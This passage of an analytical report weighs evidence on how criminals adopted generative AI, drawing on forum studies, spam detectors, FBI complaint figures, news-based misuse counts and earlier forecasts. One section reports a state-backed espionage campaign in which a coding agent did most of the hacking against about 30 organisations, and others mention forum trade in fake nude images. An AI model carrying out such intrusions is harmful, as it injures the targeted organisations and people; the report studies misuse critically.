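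The exclusion also removes some of the people most likely to have adopted first. Low-level forums attract beginners and tinkerers, who can try out an image generator without running a criminal business. Hughes and colleagues included such forums and found an advertisement from the second quarter of 2023 offering fake nude pictures of any woman for a dollar each. Customers could buy these images less than a year after Stable Diffusion's release, while the forums' programmers were still learning what chatbots could do. One advertisement can't show how common the trade was, but it makes any ranking that leaves out sexual images hard to trust.

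The Dread data can't fill this gap, because Sundriyal and colleagues chose communities concerned with fraud. "Deepfake" was the third most common AI term in those communities, with 218 matches, but it may often refer to fake faces used to pass identity checks.

### From hacking to laundering

Sundriyal and colleagues studied where in a fraud AI is used. They arranged the nine communities by six stages they had defined, from the tools needed to break into a computer to the laundering of the proceeds, and counted mentions of AI in each.

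| Stage of a fraud | AI mentions, 58 months before ChatGPT | AI mentions after ChatGPT | Share of the stage's posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 14 | 668 | 1.04% |
| Obtaining stolen data | 6 | 90 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 58 | 228 | 0.17% |
| Forged identities | 5 | 25 | 0.18% |
| Execution | 0 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering | 0 | 5 | 0.04% |

The hacking community produced 62% of the mentions. AI first came up in the execution community in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in the laundering community in February 2025, 27 months after it. Sundriyal and colleagues infer that new capabilities appear among people who exchange technical knowledge long before they reach those who carry out frauds. They offer the 18 and 27 months as a preliminary estimate of the delay.

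Those delays are based on three and five mentions, respectively. If the three execution mentions had fallen at random over the 38 months after ChatGPT's release, the probability that all three came after the eighteenth month would be (20/38)³, or about 15%. An 18-month wait could therefore easily happen by chance in a small community that rarely mentions AI.

For laundering, the same calculation gives (11/38)⁵, or about 0.2%, which looks much more like a real delay. But the calculation assumes that the five mentions were independent. All five were in comments rather than opening posts, so they may have come from a single conversation. If they did, they count as one event, and the probability that it would fall so late is 29%. Reading the five comments would show which calculation applies.

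Treating a community as a stage is also a problem. The execution community is a board about banks, where members discuss security checks and fraud alerts. Someone who had used a chatbot to write to victims would more naturally mention it on the general fraud board, which Sundriyal and colleagues assigned to an earlier stage. The lack of such mentions on the banking board may therefore reflect the board's subject more than what fraudsters were doing.

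The number of comments a post attracts is another measure of how familiar AI had become. In the hacking community, posts about AI attracted about as many comments as other posts. On the boards for stolen card data, they attracted a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that AI had become routine among the hackers but was still a novelty to the card thieves. The figure for AI posts on the card boards comes from only 29 posts, but the approach is promising because people tend to stop remarking on a tool once they use it every day.

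### Who posts and who keeps quiet

On Dread, 8.8% of accounts wrote 48.4% of all posts and comments, and the typical account outside that group was active for less than a day. In a count of comments that mention ChatGPT, one enthusiast who mentions it in 50 comments outweighs 40 members who use it and mention it once each.

Dupont and colleagues point out that police officers and security analysts join cybercrime forums under false identities and have to post regularly to be believed, so an unknown number of the messages don't come from criminals. Sellers also exaggerate what their products can do. One of the paper's three authors works for Flare Systems, the security company that supplied the data and the search tool. The company would benefit if criminals looked advanced, but the paper's conclusions are cautious.

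A fraudster with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it, because describing it creates competitors and may attract the police. Hughes and colleagues accept this but think the lack of discussion is still informative. Members gain status by demonstrating new methods, and sellers would be eager to advertise a tool that worked. Members did discuss AI at length where it had changed a business, as in search-engine spam.

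That argument works for open forums and the people who use them to show off or sell, but it is weaker for professional gangs and government hackers, whom the study did not cover. On CrimeBB, discussion of defrauding companies with faked video was largely speculative, although the $25 million video-call theft had already happened. Hughes and colleagues suspect that more professional groups commit such fraud. Anyone watching only the open forums would have missed that criminals were already using this capability.

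The forums occasionally contain direct evidence of AI use. Members complained that others were posting long chatbot-written explanations to improve their reputations, and some forum owners added chatbots to revive interest. There was also a busy trade in chatbot accounts. Unlike asking about WormGPT, these are examples of adoption, but they don't show how much AI helped anyone commit a crime.

### Into 2026

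Most of these data are older than the models that made AI a serious hacking tool. Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290. They found that members began adopting Claude in large numbers in January to write code, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. As before, most of the code was ordinary software that an illegal business needs.

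This finding fits the idea that criminals follow industry, and the prediction that people who can't tolerate errors will adopt a tool when it becomes more reliable. However, of the 575 threads the researchers read for this period, a language model had picked 548 by looking for discussion of AI coding. In the earlier round, the researchers found that threads picked this way, when read alone, made coding seem far more common than it was. The count of all threads that mention Claude rose rapidly in early 2026, which is better evidence that something changed.

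Most of these people did not get rich by adopting AI. Members announced programs they had finished with AI, then complained that nobody would pay for them. Freelance work became scarce and prices fell, and some members took low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud. Scammers sold other members fake access to Claude. Members had also begun to discuss AI agents, mostly for doing dull administrative jobs and running fake accounts.

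The University of Edinburgh announced the study under the headline *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, which therefore describes the years up to 2025 better than 2026. In the announcement, the researchers advised industry "don't panic yet". The newer threads are consistent with that advice, since the members who took up AI coding were still finding it hard to profit.

Sophos' *AI in the underground*, a security company's collection of forum posts up to April 2026, shows more commercial activity. Since January, the company's researchers had noticed more offers to hire people who could use AI on others' behalf. One established seller launched a market for stolen company data and promised that software would pick out the valuable files. Sophos did not check the sellers' claims or count the posts, so its examples show what sellers thought would attract buyers. Dupont has proposed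 tracking the share of products advertised with such claims as a warning signal.

The same posts include reactions to Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that this model could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks about as well as highly skilled researchers, and that it would not release the model to the public. Sophos found some forum members sceptical and many others speculating about what such AI could do, since they had no access to it. The additional CrimeBB threads end three months after the announcement, too soon to show how malware authors would use such a capable model once they had access to one.

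## What spam samples, fraud complaints and incident reports show

Criminals can keep a profitable method off the forums, but they have to send spam to people for it to work. Emails, victims' complaints and news stories provide evidence of misuse that reached its targets, and this evidence doesn't depend on what offenders choose to tell one another.

### Spam and targeted fraud

Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda, an email-security company, to analyze hundreds of thousands of unwanted or malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), by April 2025 AI was writing 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise messages. In these messages, a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier and asks a senior employee to transfer money.

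Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a program wrote a particular email. The researchers therefore assumed that people had written every email sent before ChatGPT's release. Any of those emails that a detector labels as AI-written counts as a false alarm, so the false alarm rate can be measured on real spam. The researchers also tested the detectors on emails they had generated with AI.

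Both kinds of error matter. If a detector flags a share f of a month's emails, catches a share s of those that AI wrote, and wrongly flags a share e of the rest, the true AI share is

a = (f − e) / (s − e)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector flags 41% of the emails, catches 80% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Subtracting the 2% false-alarm rate from both the 41% and the 80% gives 0.39 / 0.78, so the true share of AI-written emails is 50%. The researchers tried three detectors and took their estimates from the most precise one. All three showed a steady rise in AI-written emails after ChatGPT's release. The researchers regard their estimates of 51% and 14% as minimums.

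The assumption about older emails could hide the earliest adopters. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to selected customers since 2020, so a few spammers may have used it before ChatGPT existed. The method would count their emails as false alarms, and the estimated curve would start at zero whether or not spammers were already using AI.

The gap between 51% and 14% fits the prediction that people who can tolerate errors adopt first. Barracuda found AI-written spam emails that looked like rewordings of one another, perhaps because the senders were testing which versions got past filters or attracted more clicks. Someone writing a single email to a finance director has less use for such testing. But the detectors may also explain part of the gap, since a two-line payment request contains little text to analyze. Because the figures count emails, not senders, a few large spam operations could have produced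 most of the rise.

More AI-written spam does not necessarily mean more harm. The AI-written emails had better grammar and a more formal style than the others, but put readers under about the same time pressure. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, quotes Wei Hao, the study's lead author, as saying that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails and had not changed their strategies.

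Mimecast, another email-security company, ran its own detector on 200,000 samples of general email and found that AI writing was increasing there too. Testing whether spammers adopted AI earlier than office workers would require running the same detector on both groups' email, month by month.

Such measurements may get harder. Sublime Security, which also sells email protection, quotes a warning that reliable detection of AI text may become impossible as models write more like people. If detection gets worse, s in the equation will fall. A researcher who kept using the old value would see the AI share level off while spammers' actual use was still growing, and might wrongly conclude that adoption had reached the flat top of an S-shaped curve.

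Detectors of AI-written text give very different results. *Beyond speculation* (2025) applied two of them to a collection of texts that professional fact-checkers had examined, and estimated that AI had written at least 1.5% to 15% of those from 2023. It used older texts as a baseline, but noted that some of these might have passed through earlier software, such as translation programs.

Later figures from security companies differ even more. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) describes data from Hoxhunt, which runs phishing simulations for employees. For most of 2025, AI-generated phishing made up less than 5% of the attacks Hoxhunt observed, and then it increased 14-fold. SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security* dates the jump to December. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline'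 for hackers last year* reports that Kaseya, an IT company, cites a figure of 83% for AI in phishing. The companies sell defences against these attacks, and they may also be counting different things. For example, a criminal who asks a chatbot to correct one sentence of an email has used AI, but few people would call that email AI-generated.

If the share Hoxhunt measured started at 4%, a 14-fold rise would have taken it to 56%. The hypothetical illicit users in the Bass example needed a year for a similar rise. A jump within weeks therefore looks more like a few large senders switching at once than thousands of fraudsters separately deciding to try AI. Someone might also have added AI to a phishing kit, a ready-made package of fake websites and messages that many criminals use. A change in Hoxhunt's detector could also have produced the jump.

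The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, counts attacks without estimating how many used AI. In its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), the number of business email compromise attacks that asked for a wire transfer rose by 88%, and the average amount requested rose by 45% to $61,732, so fraudsters were trying to steal about 2.7 times as much in total. AI may have helped, but a few gangs hiring more staff could have produced the same figures.

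### Spam pages on Facebook

Spammers also started using image generators. In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024), Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied more than 100 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-made pictures. The people running the pages seemed to want money or attention and showed little interest in politics. One of the pictures was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023, with about 40 million views.

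Spammers were posting AI-generated images on Facebook only about a year after the release of Stable Diffusion. They didn't need to fool everyone, and Facebook's recommendations showed the images to people who had never followed the pages. But DiResta and Goldstein selected pages that posted AI images, so their study doesn't measure what share of Facebook's spammers had adopted the tools.

### Complaints to the FBI

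Complaints measure harm more directly than spam samples do, because many of the people who file them have lost money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 AI-related complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and accounted for 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

A complaint counts as "AI-related" if the information in it refers to AI, even if nobody has established that the criminal used it. A grandmother may realise that a caller copied her grandson's voice once she reaches the real grandson, but a well-written email gives no such clue. The share of complaints that mention AI therefore varies with how easily victims can notice it.

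| Type of crime | Complaints in 2025 | Complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

Barracuda's researchers estimated that AI wrote at least one in seven business email compromise messages in April 2025, but only about one in 180 complaints about that crime mentioned AI. The two figures cover different emails, and most attempts never lead to a complaint. Still, a gap this large suggests that most victims of AI-written emails did not know AI was involved.

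SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the $893 million a floor, and the FBI also says that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Losses from email fraud are surely undercounted for this reason. But for investment fraud, which accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, the figure could be too low or too high. Some of these schemes use fake videos of celebrities, while others promise profits from a trading program supposedly run by AI. Losses to the second kind could be counted as AI-related because the victim mentions AI, even if the program never existed.

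The average loss is also higher in AI-related complaints, at about $40,000 compared with $20,700 for all complaints. At least two-thirds of the difference comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but 7% of all complaints. Among investment complaints, the average loss was about $145,000 where the complaint mentioned AI and $118,500 overall. Among all other complaints, the averages were $14,500 and $13,100. These figures are weak evidence that AI doubles what a fraudster can take from each victim.

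Voice copying is one of the best-known AI frauds but accounts for a small part of reported losses. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble. That is less than 1% of reported AI-related losses, though many victims may be too embarrassed to complain.

The FBI did not track AI-related complaints before 2025, so the figures cannot show a trend. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025. Even if all the AI-related losses had been new, they would account for only about a fifth of that increase.

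### A jump in November 2022

If earlier records don't label which crimes involved AI, researchers can test whether total crime changed when AI tools became available. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) does this with an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the data before an event and tests whether the level or slope changes afterwards. The event was ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

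Their first data set came from AbuseIPDB, a website where system administrators report internet addresses that attack or spam them. It held 464 million reported addresses from January 2022 to October 2023. The second came from Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency scams, and held 281,115 reports from January 2021 to October 2023. For each set, they fitted this equation to the weekly counts:

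Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × intervention + β₃ × time after intervention + εₜ

Yₜ is the number of reports in week t, and εₜ is the part of that number the trend doesn't explain. "Intervention" is 0 before the release and 1 after it, so β₂ measures a sudden jump. "Time after intervention" counts the weeks since the release, so β₃ measures a change in the growth rate.

| | Malicious addresses per week | Cryptocurrency scam reports per week |
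|---|---|---|
| Starting level (β₀) | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Weekly growth before the release (β₁) | 14,110 | 4.2 |
| Jump at the release (β₂) | 1,120,000 | 722 |
| Change in weekly growth afterwards (β₃) | −16,670 | 10.2 |

The release came about 48 weeks into the AbuseIPDB data. By then, the earlier trend had reached 3,931,000 + 48 × 14,110, or about 4.6 million addresses a week. Adding the jump gives 5.7 million, an increase of 24%. For cryptocurrency scams, the same calculation gives a rise from about 950 reports a week to 1,670, or 76%. Both jumps are too large to be explained by random variation in the model.

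After the jump, scam reports grew faster than before, while the number of malicious addresses went from growing by 14,110 a week to shrinking by about 2,560. Luu and Samuel call this decline trivial compared with the jump, but over 47 weeks the gap between the fitted line and the old trend narrowed from 1.12 million addresses to about 330,000. The change in slope could be due to chance, so it isn't clear that the effect faded.

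Luu and Samuel repeated the analysis with a model that allows each week's count to depend on the previous week's, and for the scams they also controlled for the price of bitcoin. The jumps remained, but the faster growth in scam reports was no longer distinguishable from chance. The fitted lines for scams add up to only about 163,000 reports over the stated period, so more than 100,000 of the 281,115 reports seem to be missing from the regression.

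The larger problem is that the equation includes a date but no measure of AI, so β₂ picks up everything that changed around the end of November 2022. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, which left many anxious customers for fraudsters to approach. The count would also rise without any extra crime if either website became better known or began receiving automatic reports from a large company.

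The date also fits the arrival of generative AI poorly. Luu and Samuel call ChatGPT the first commercial generative model, but OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, and Stable Diffusion had been out for three months. Adoption normally starts slowly, so a new criminal tool should first appear as a gradual change in the trend rather than an immediate jump. It is hard to see how ChatGPT could have added a million malicious addresses a week almost at once, when members of cybercrime forums were still learning what it could do.

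A better test would add a comparison series, such as counts of a crime that a chatbot cannot help with. If that crime also jumped, something else must have caused at least part of the rise. Another check is to rerun the model with false release dates, such as July 2022. If one of them produced a similar jump, the November result would mean little. Luu and Samuel note that a comparison series would strengthen the method, and caution against treating their results as proof of causation.

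Studies of scam messages also have trouble separating AI's effect from other causes. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) examined text-message scams that people had posted on Reddit and found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to get the recipient to reply. ChatGPT became popular in that period, but phishing kits were also spreading, and the researchers could not tell which messages AI had written. More than 95% of the scams resembled others in meaning but not in sentence structure, a pattern that either chatbots or people rewording a script could produce.

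### What reaches the newspapers

News reports usually name the tool and describe what someone did with it. Complaints and weekly totals rarely include these details. For *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Marchal, Xu and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, collected reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They used software that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, and also searched for keywords by hand. After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, they had 191 cases. Two of the researchers read each report and recorded the tactics and, where possible, the goal.

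Influencing public opinion was the most common goal, at 27%, followed by making money (21%), fraud (18%) and harassment (6%). Another 15% of cases were demonstrations by researchers, mostly of ways to attack AI systems, and only 1% were cyberattacks. Most of the misuse required little skill. In nearly nine cases out of ten, people used abilities the AI was designed to have, such as imitating a voice or producing large amounts of text.

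The paper describes these percentages as shares of cases, but its table counts tactics. A political campaign that combined a cloned voice, fake accounts and a false document would count three times, while a simple telephone fraud would count once. The table has 249 entries for 191 cases, so the ranking partly reflects how many tactics each kind of misuse involves.

Ranking the entries by goal can also make sexual misuse look rare, because the table spreads it over several goals. Non-consensual intimate imagery and sexual images of children account for 31 of the 249 entries, or 12%, which is twice the figure for harassment. Half of the entries for intimate imagery are under making money, because people were selling the pictures or charging to "undress" a woman in a photograph.

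Political fakes probably rank first partly because they are the easiest to find. A fake recording of a candidate has to reach voters to have any effect, and journalists are among the first to hear it. Spammers and fraudsters avoid attention, and few editors want to cover another badly written advertisement. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the press may overlook covert operations and less noticeable harm. Their count also gives the $25 million video-call theft the same weight as a misleading campaign picture.

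Incident databases also depend on press coverage. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than the year before, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Either more misuse or more reporting on AI could explain the rise.

News coverage of research can end up recorded as an AI incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs another database, which logs news coverage of AI harms. Its entry for the Barracuda study, *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), records a finding about three years of email as an incident in June 2025. According to the entry's AI-generated summary, AI writes over half of "all spam and malicious emails", but the study's figure for business email compromise was 14%, and its emails came from one company's data.

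### What AI companies catch

AI companies can see misuse that never reaches a victim or the news, because they have records of what people asked their models to do. In February 2024, OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft had closed accounts belonging to five state-backed hacking groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had mostly used the models for routine work such as translation, research and finding errors in code.

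State-backed hackers moved quickly when coding agents appeared. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, less than seven months after releasing Claude Code as a public preview.

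Members of ordinary cybercrime forums began adopting Claude in large numbers only in January 2026. If the two kinds of evidence are comparable, the state-backed group was at least four months ahead, as we would expect from Rogers's findings about rich farmers. The agent sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work, which would stop a beginner, but a professional team would only have to spend time checking them.

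State-backed groups may also look like early adopters because companies search for them. Security teams have tracked some of these groups for years and know their methods, so their accounts are easier to spot than an ordinary fraudster's. A company that hires more investigators will probably report more misuse, even if misuse hasn't increased. Like the chat logs, these reports don't cover the use of privately run open-weight models.

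The cases that investigators find also depend on the signs they look for. Sublime Security describes a phishing campaign, detected by Microsoft in August 2025, that hid malicious code in image files. Microsoft's own AI classified the code as AI-written, partly because of its long, over-descriptive names. Code with shorter names would have been harder to recognise as AI-written. According to ITPro, Google has also reported hackers trying to use its Gemini model. Such reports can't be added up to measure total AI misuse, because each company decides what to look for and which cases to publish.

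### How long a rise takes to appear

None of these sources records the first time someone misused a tool. The delays below therefore start from the date the tool became available, which makes them longer than delays measured from first misuse.

| Evidence | Tool and release | What became visible | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's investigation | Claude Code, February 2025 | A state-backed campaign, September 2025 | 7 months |
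| Facebook spam pages | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | An AI picture among the most viewed posts, third quarter of 2023 | about 1 year |
| Spam caught by Barracuda | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Half of spam AI-written, April 2025 | 29 months |
| Phishing seen by Hoxhunt | ChatGPT, November 2022 | A sudden jump, December 2025 | about 3 years |
| FBI complaints | ChatGPT, November 2022 | First annual count, published April 2026 | over 3 years |

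The delays depend on how much misuse we set as the threshold. Barracuda detected a rise in AI-written spam well before it made up half of all spam, and a single campaign is much easier to find than a change in how thousands of criminals work. Press reports were faster than any source in the table, since Marchal and colleagues found cases in them from 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, but a handful of cases is too few to tell whether misuse is growing.

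Publication adds a delay. Anthropic described the Claude Code campaign about two months after noticing it, and Barracuda published its April figures in June. The FBI releases each year's complaints the following spring, so a fraud that began in January 2025 first appeared in its figures 15 months later. If the FBI keeps to that schedule, nobody will be able to compare AI-related complaints in 2025 and 2026 until spring 2027.

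## How earlier forecasts of misuse compare with what came first

Because official figures arrive late, people planning a release or a law have to rely on forecasts. Between 2019 and 2025, several groups predicted how people would misuse AI, and enough has happened since to compare their predictions with events.

### GPT-3 and Codex

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020 and later did the same with Codex, a model that writes code. The company had spent years studying influence operations, which are covert or deceptive campaigns to sway public opinion. It designed its first rules and detection systems mainly to catch misleading political text from GPT-3 and malware from Codex.

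According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company stopped hundreds of users trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not foreseen or had not expected to be so common. Its examples are spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

OpenAI also misjudged what form propaganda would take. Earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so the company limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. When it allowed a few customers longer outputs, it found the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

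Spammers and role-players can both tolerate errors, so it makes sense that they came early. But OpenAI published no counts. It also admitted customers from a waiting list and reviewed their planned uses, so a propagandist had good reason to stay away or lie, and a careful one may have escaped notice. The account therefore covers the misuse OpenAI caught, which may differ from the most common misuse.

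OpenAI could have predicted the role-play, though perhaps not its racism, because AI Dungeon's players had been acting out stories with GPT-2 for six months before GPT-3 became available. OpenAI also mentions that erotic text tended to accompany misuse, and that existing safety tests didn't measure it. Erotic text could therefore have been a useful warning sign, but the company gives no figure for how closely it was linked to misuse.

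### Twenty crimes on sticky notes

In February 2019, researchers at University College London invited 31 people to a two-day workshop on how criminals might use AI over the next 15 years. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the public sector, including the police and defence, and seven from companies. They ranked 20 crimes in order of concern and put fake audio and video first (Greatrix, 2020, *AI enabled future crime*).

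The participants worked in small groups. They wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it on four grids, for harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat. Each grid had most of its spaces in the middle, so a group could give extreme scores to only a few crimes. The organisers averaged the groups' scores, put them on a common scale and combined them:

severity = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

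"Min" means the smaller of the two sums. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fake product reviews score +1 for achievability and +1 for difficulty of defeat, but −1.5 for harm and −1 for profit. The first pair adds up to 2 and the second to −2.5, so the severity is −2.5. Fake reviews would rank near the bottom of the list even if anyone could start writing them immediately.

The top six threats were fake audio and video, driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Criminals have since used faked voices and faces in some large thefts, and phishers now use AI. The forecast runs to 2034, so an attack with a driverless car could still happen in that time, but the participants rated it highly achievable when fully driverless cars did not yet exist.

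Some of the earliest widespread misuse came from lower down the list. The participants put the manipulation of Google's search rankings in the bottom group, but Hughes and colleagues found that the uptake of chatbots on cybercrime forums was clearest in search-engine spam. "Snake oil", meaning products that only pretend to use AI, ranked in the middle and may account for part of the investment losses that the FBI now counts as AI-related.

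The list had no separate entry for sexual images made without consent. The participants discussed fake video as a way to trick elderly parents, get into secure systems or discredit public figures. Yet Reddit had banned r/deepfakes a year before the workshop. A count of what people were already making with face-swapping programs would have put fake pornography on the list.

How the participants judged severity may explain the omission. They tended to rate crimes against one person below crimes that could reach many, so they put AI-assisted stalking near the bottom, though they accepted that it can do extreme damage. A fake nude also has one victim, but one program can produce fake nudes of thousands of women.

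### Automated propaganda

Thirty experts on AI and disinformation met in October 2021 at a workshop organised by OpenAI, Stanford University and Georgetown University. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues drew on these discussions in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), and judged with high confidence that language models would be useful to propagandists. They thought more groups might attempt campaigns and firms selling propaganda for hire would become more important. Campaigns might also become harder to detect, since a model can word every message differently. They suggested propagandists might use chatbots to argue with people one at a time.

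They were less sure how quickly any of this would happen. One unknown they listed was when easy-to-use writing tools would reach the public, though ChatGPT had come out a few weeks before they published.

The early uses cited in forecasts of AI propaganda were mostly experiments and stunts. One researcher had posted more than 30,000 model-written messages on 4chan. A medical student had used GPT-2 to write comments for a public consultation in Idaho. Researchers had also sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3. On some topics, the legislators answered both kinds equally often. These trials showed that propagandists could use language models, but gave no evidence that any had adopted them.

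States did start using generative AI. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) describes fake videos that a China-based operation spread before Taiwan's election in January 2024. Microsoft called this its first confirmed case of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election. But the gains seem to have been small. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that AI had made covert networks only slightly more productive. Meta has an interest in playing down propaganda on its platforms, though it also reported removing about 20 new operations that year.

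Spammers seem to have adopted generative AI more eagerly, judging by the Facebook pages they filled with AI-made pictures.

Goldstein and colleagues had already described an obstacle that may explain the difference. A propagandist needs a model, access to it, a way to distribute the text and an audience that believes it. A language model makes the text cheaper to produce but does little to help him find that audience. A spammer also has to reach people, but he can profit from a few clicks.

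### The elections of 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called false information the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was making it worse. About two billion people could vote in national elections that year.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in Wired magazine's list of AI use in the year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used an AI copy of it to speak to voters. Four other cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception worldwide. They estimated that each piece of deceptive content would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

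Wired's list is surely incomplete, and a similar list from the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries. But other evidence also suggests AI played a small part. The News Literacy Project, an American charity, found that "cheap fakes", such as misleadingly edited or slowed-down videos, were seven times as common as AI-made fakes in the U.S. campaign. Clegg reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on Meta's platforms during the major elections.

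The best-known fake of the year was a robocall in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the call took 20 minutes and $1 to make, and nobody repeated the tactic.

Data that could have improved the forecasts were available by May 2024. That month, TechInformed reported that the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security had found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, or 17%. The centre still warned of wider damage to democracy. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, the centre reported after the U.S. election that the volume of viral AI disinformation there was far higher but still moderate.

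A forecast based on the 2024 figures would have badly underestimated spending on AI-generated political ads in 2026. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that spending in 2024 was at most about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. The number of ads was modest. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, noted that many didn't disclose the use of AI. By late October the count had passed 200, according to Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*.

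American campaigns had become enthusiastic users of AI and were paying to promote the ads they made with it. Their spending measures adoption but doesn't measure harm, because an AI-generated ad may show a harmless cartoon or make an opponent appear to say something he never said. Nobody yet knows how much these ads affected voters.

Fraudsters also took advantage of elections. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) lists financial scams among the main misuses of AI around the 2025 elections, along with attempts to reduce turnout and more sophisticated disinformation.

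### Cyberattacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses words with fixed probability ranges in its forecasts, which makes them easier to check than most. In January 2024, it predicted in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would mainly help attackers deceive people. It expected that novices would gain the most in phishing, and that advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 and would at first require the resources and expertise of highly capable states.

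Events followed roughly that order. AI-written spam spread in 2023 and 2024, and the state-backed group that used Claude Code to do most of its hacking appeared in September 2025.

The agency also thought AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week* reports that the NCSC handled 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. The increase fits the forecast, but the figures don't show how many of the attackers used AI.

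The rise did not continue either. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) describes a fairly steady rate of major incidents between October 2025 and April 2026. By April, the NCSC was tracing most of them to foreign governments, whereas in 2024 it had emphasised ransomware, which is mostly the work of criminals. Criminals may have carried out more of the smaller attacks, which these figures leave out.

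The NCSC updated its forecast in May 2025 with *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The agency expected the most important development to be AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws, and it called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%.

Anthropic noticed the Claude Code campaign four months later. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* quotes the company describing a large attack carried out "without substantial human intervention". The campaign came close to contradicting the NCSC's forecast but did not, because people still directed it. The agency had also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

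The NCSC was right to emphasise software flaws, though defenders were among the first to use the strongest models to find them. WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped identify 271 flaws in Firefox. In Witts's *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (2026), an NCSC director said that British government teams were using frontier models to find flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to uncover. Defenders had this lead partly because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

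### Would adoption data have helped?

| Forecast | Date | Misuse expected | Misuse observed early | Adoption signal available then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London workshop | February 2019 | Fake audio and video for fraud or to discredit people | Fake pornography, from 2017 | r/deepfakes and its 90,000 subscribers |
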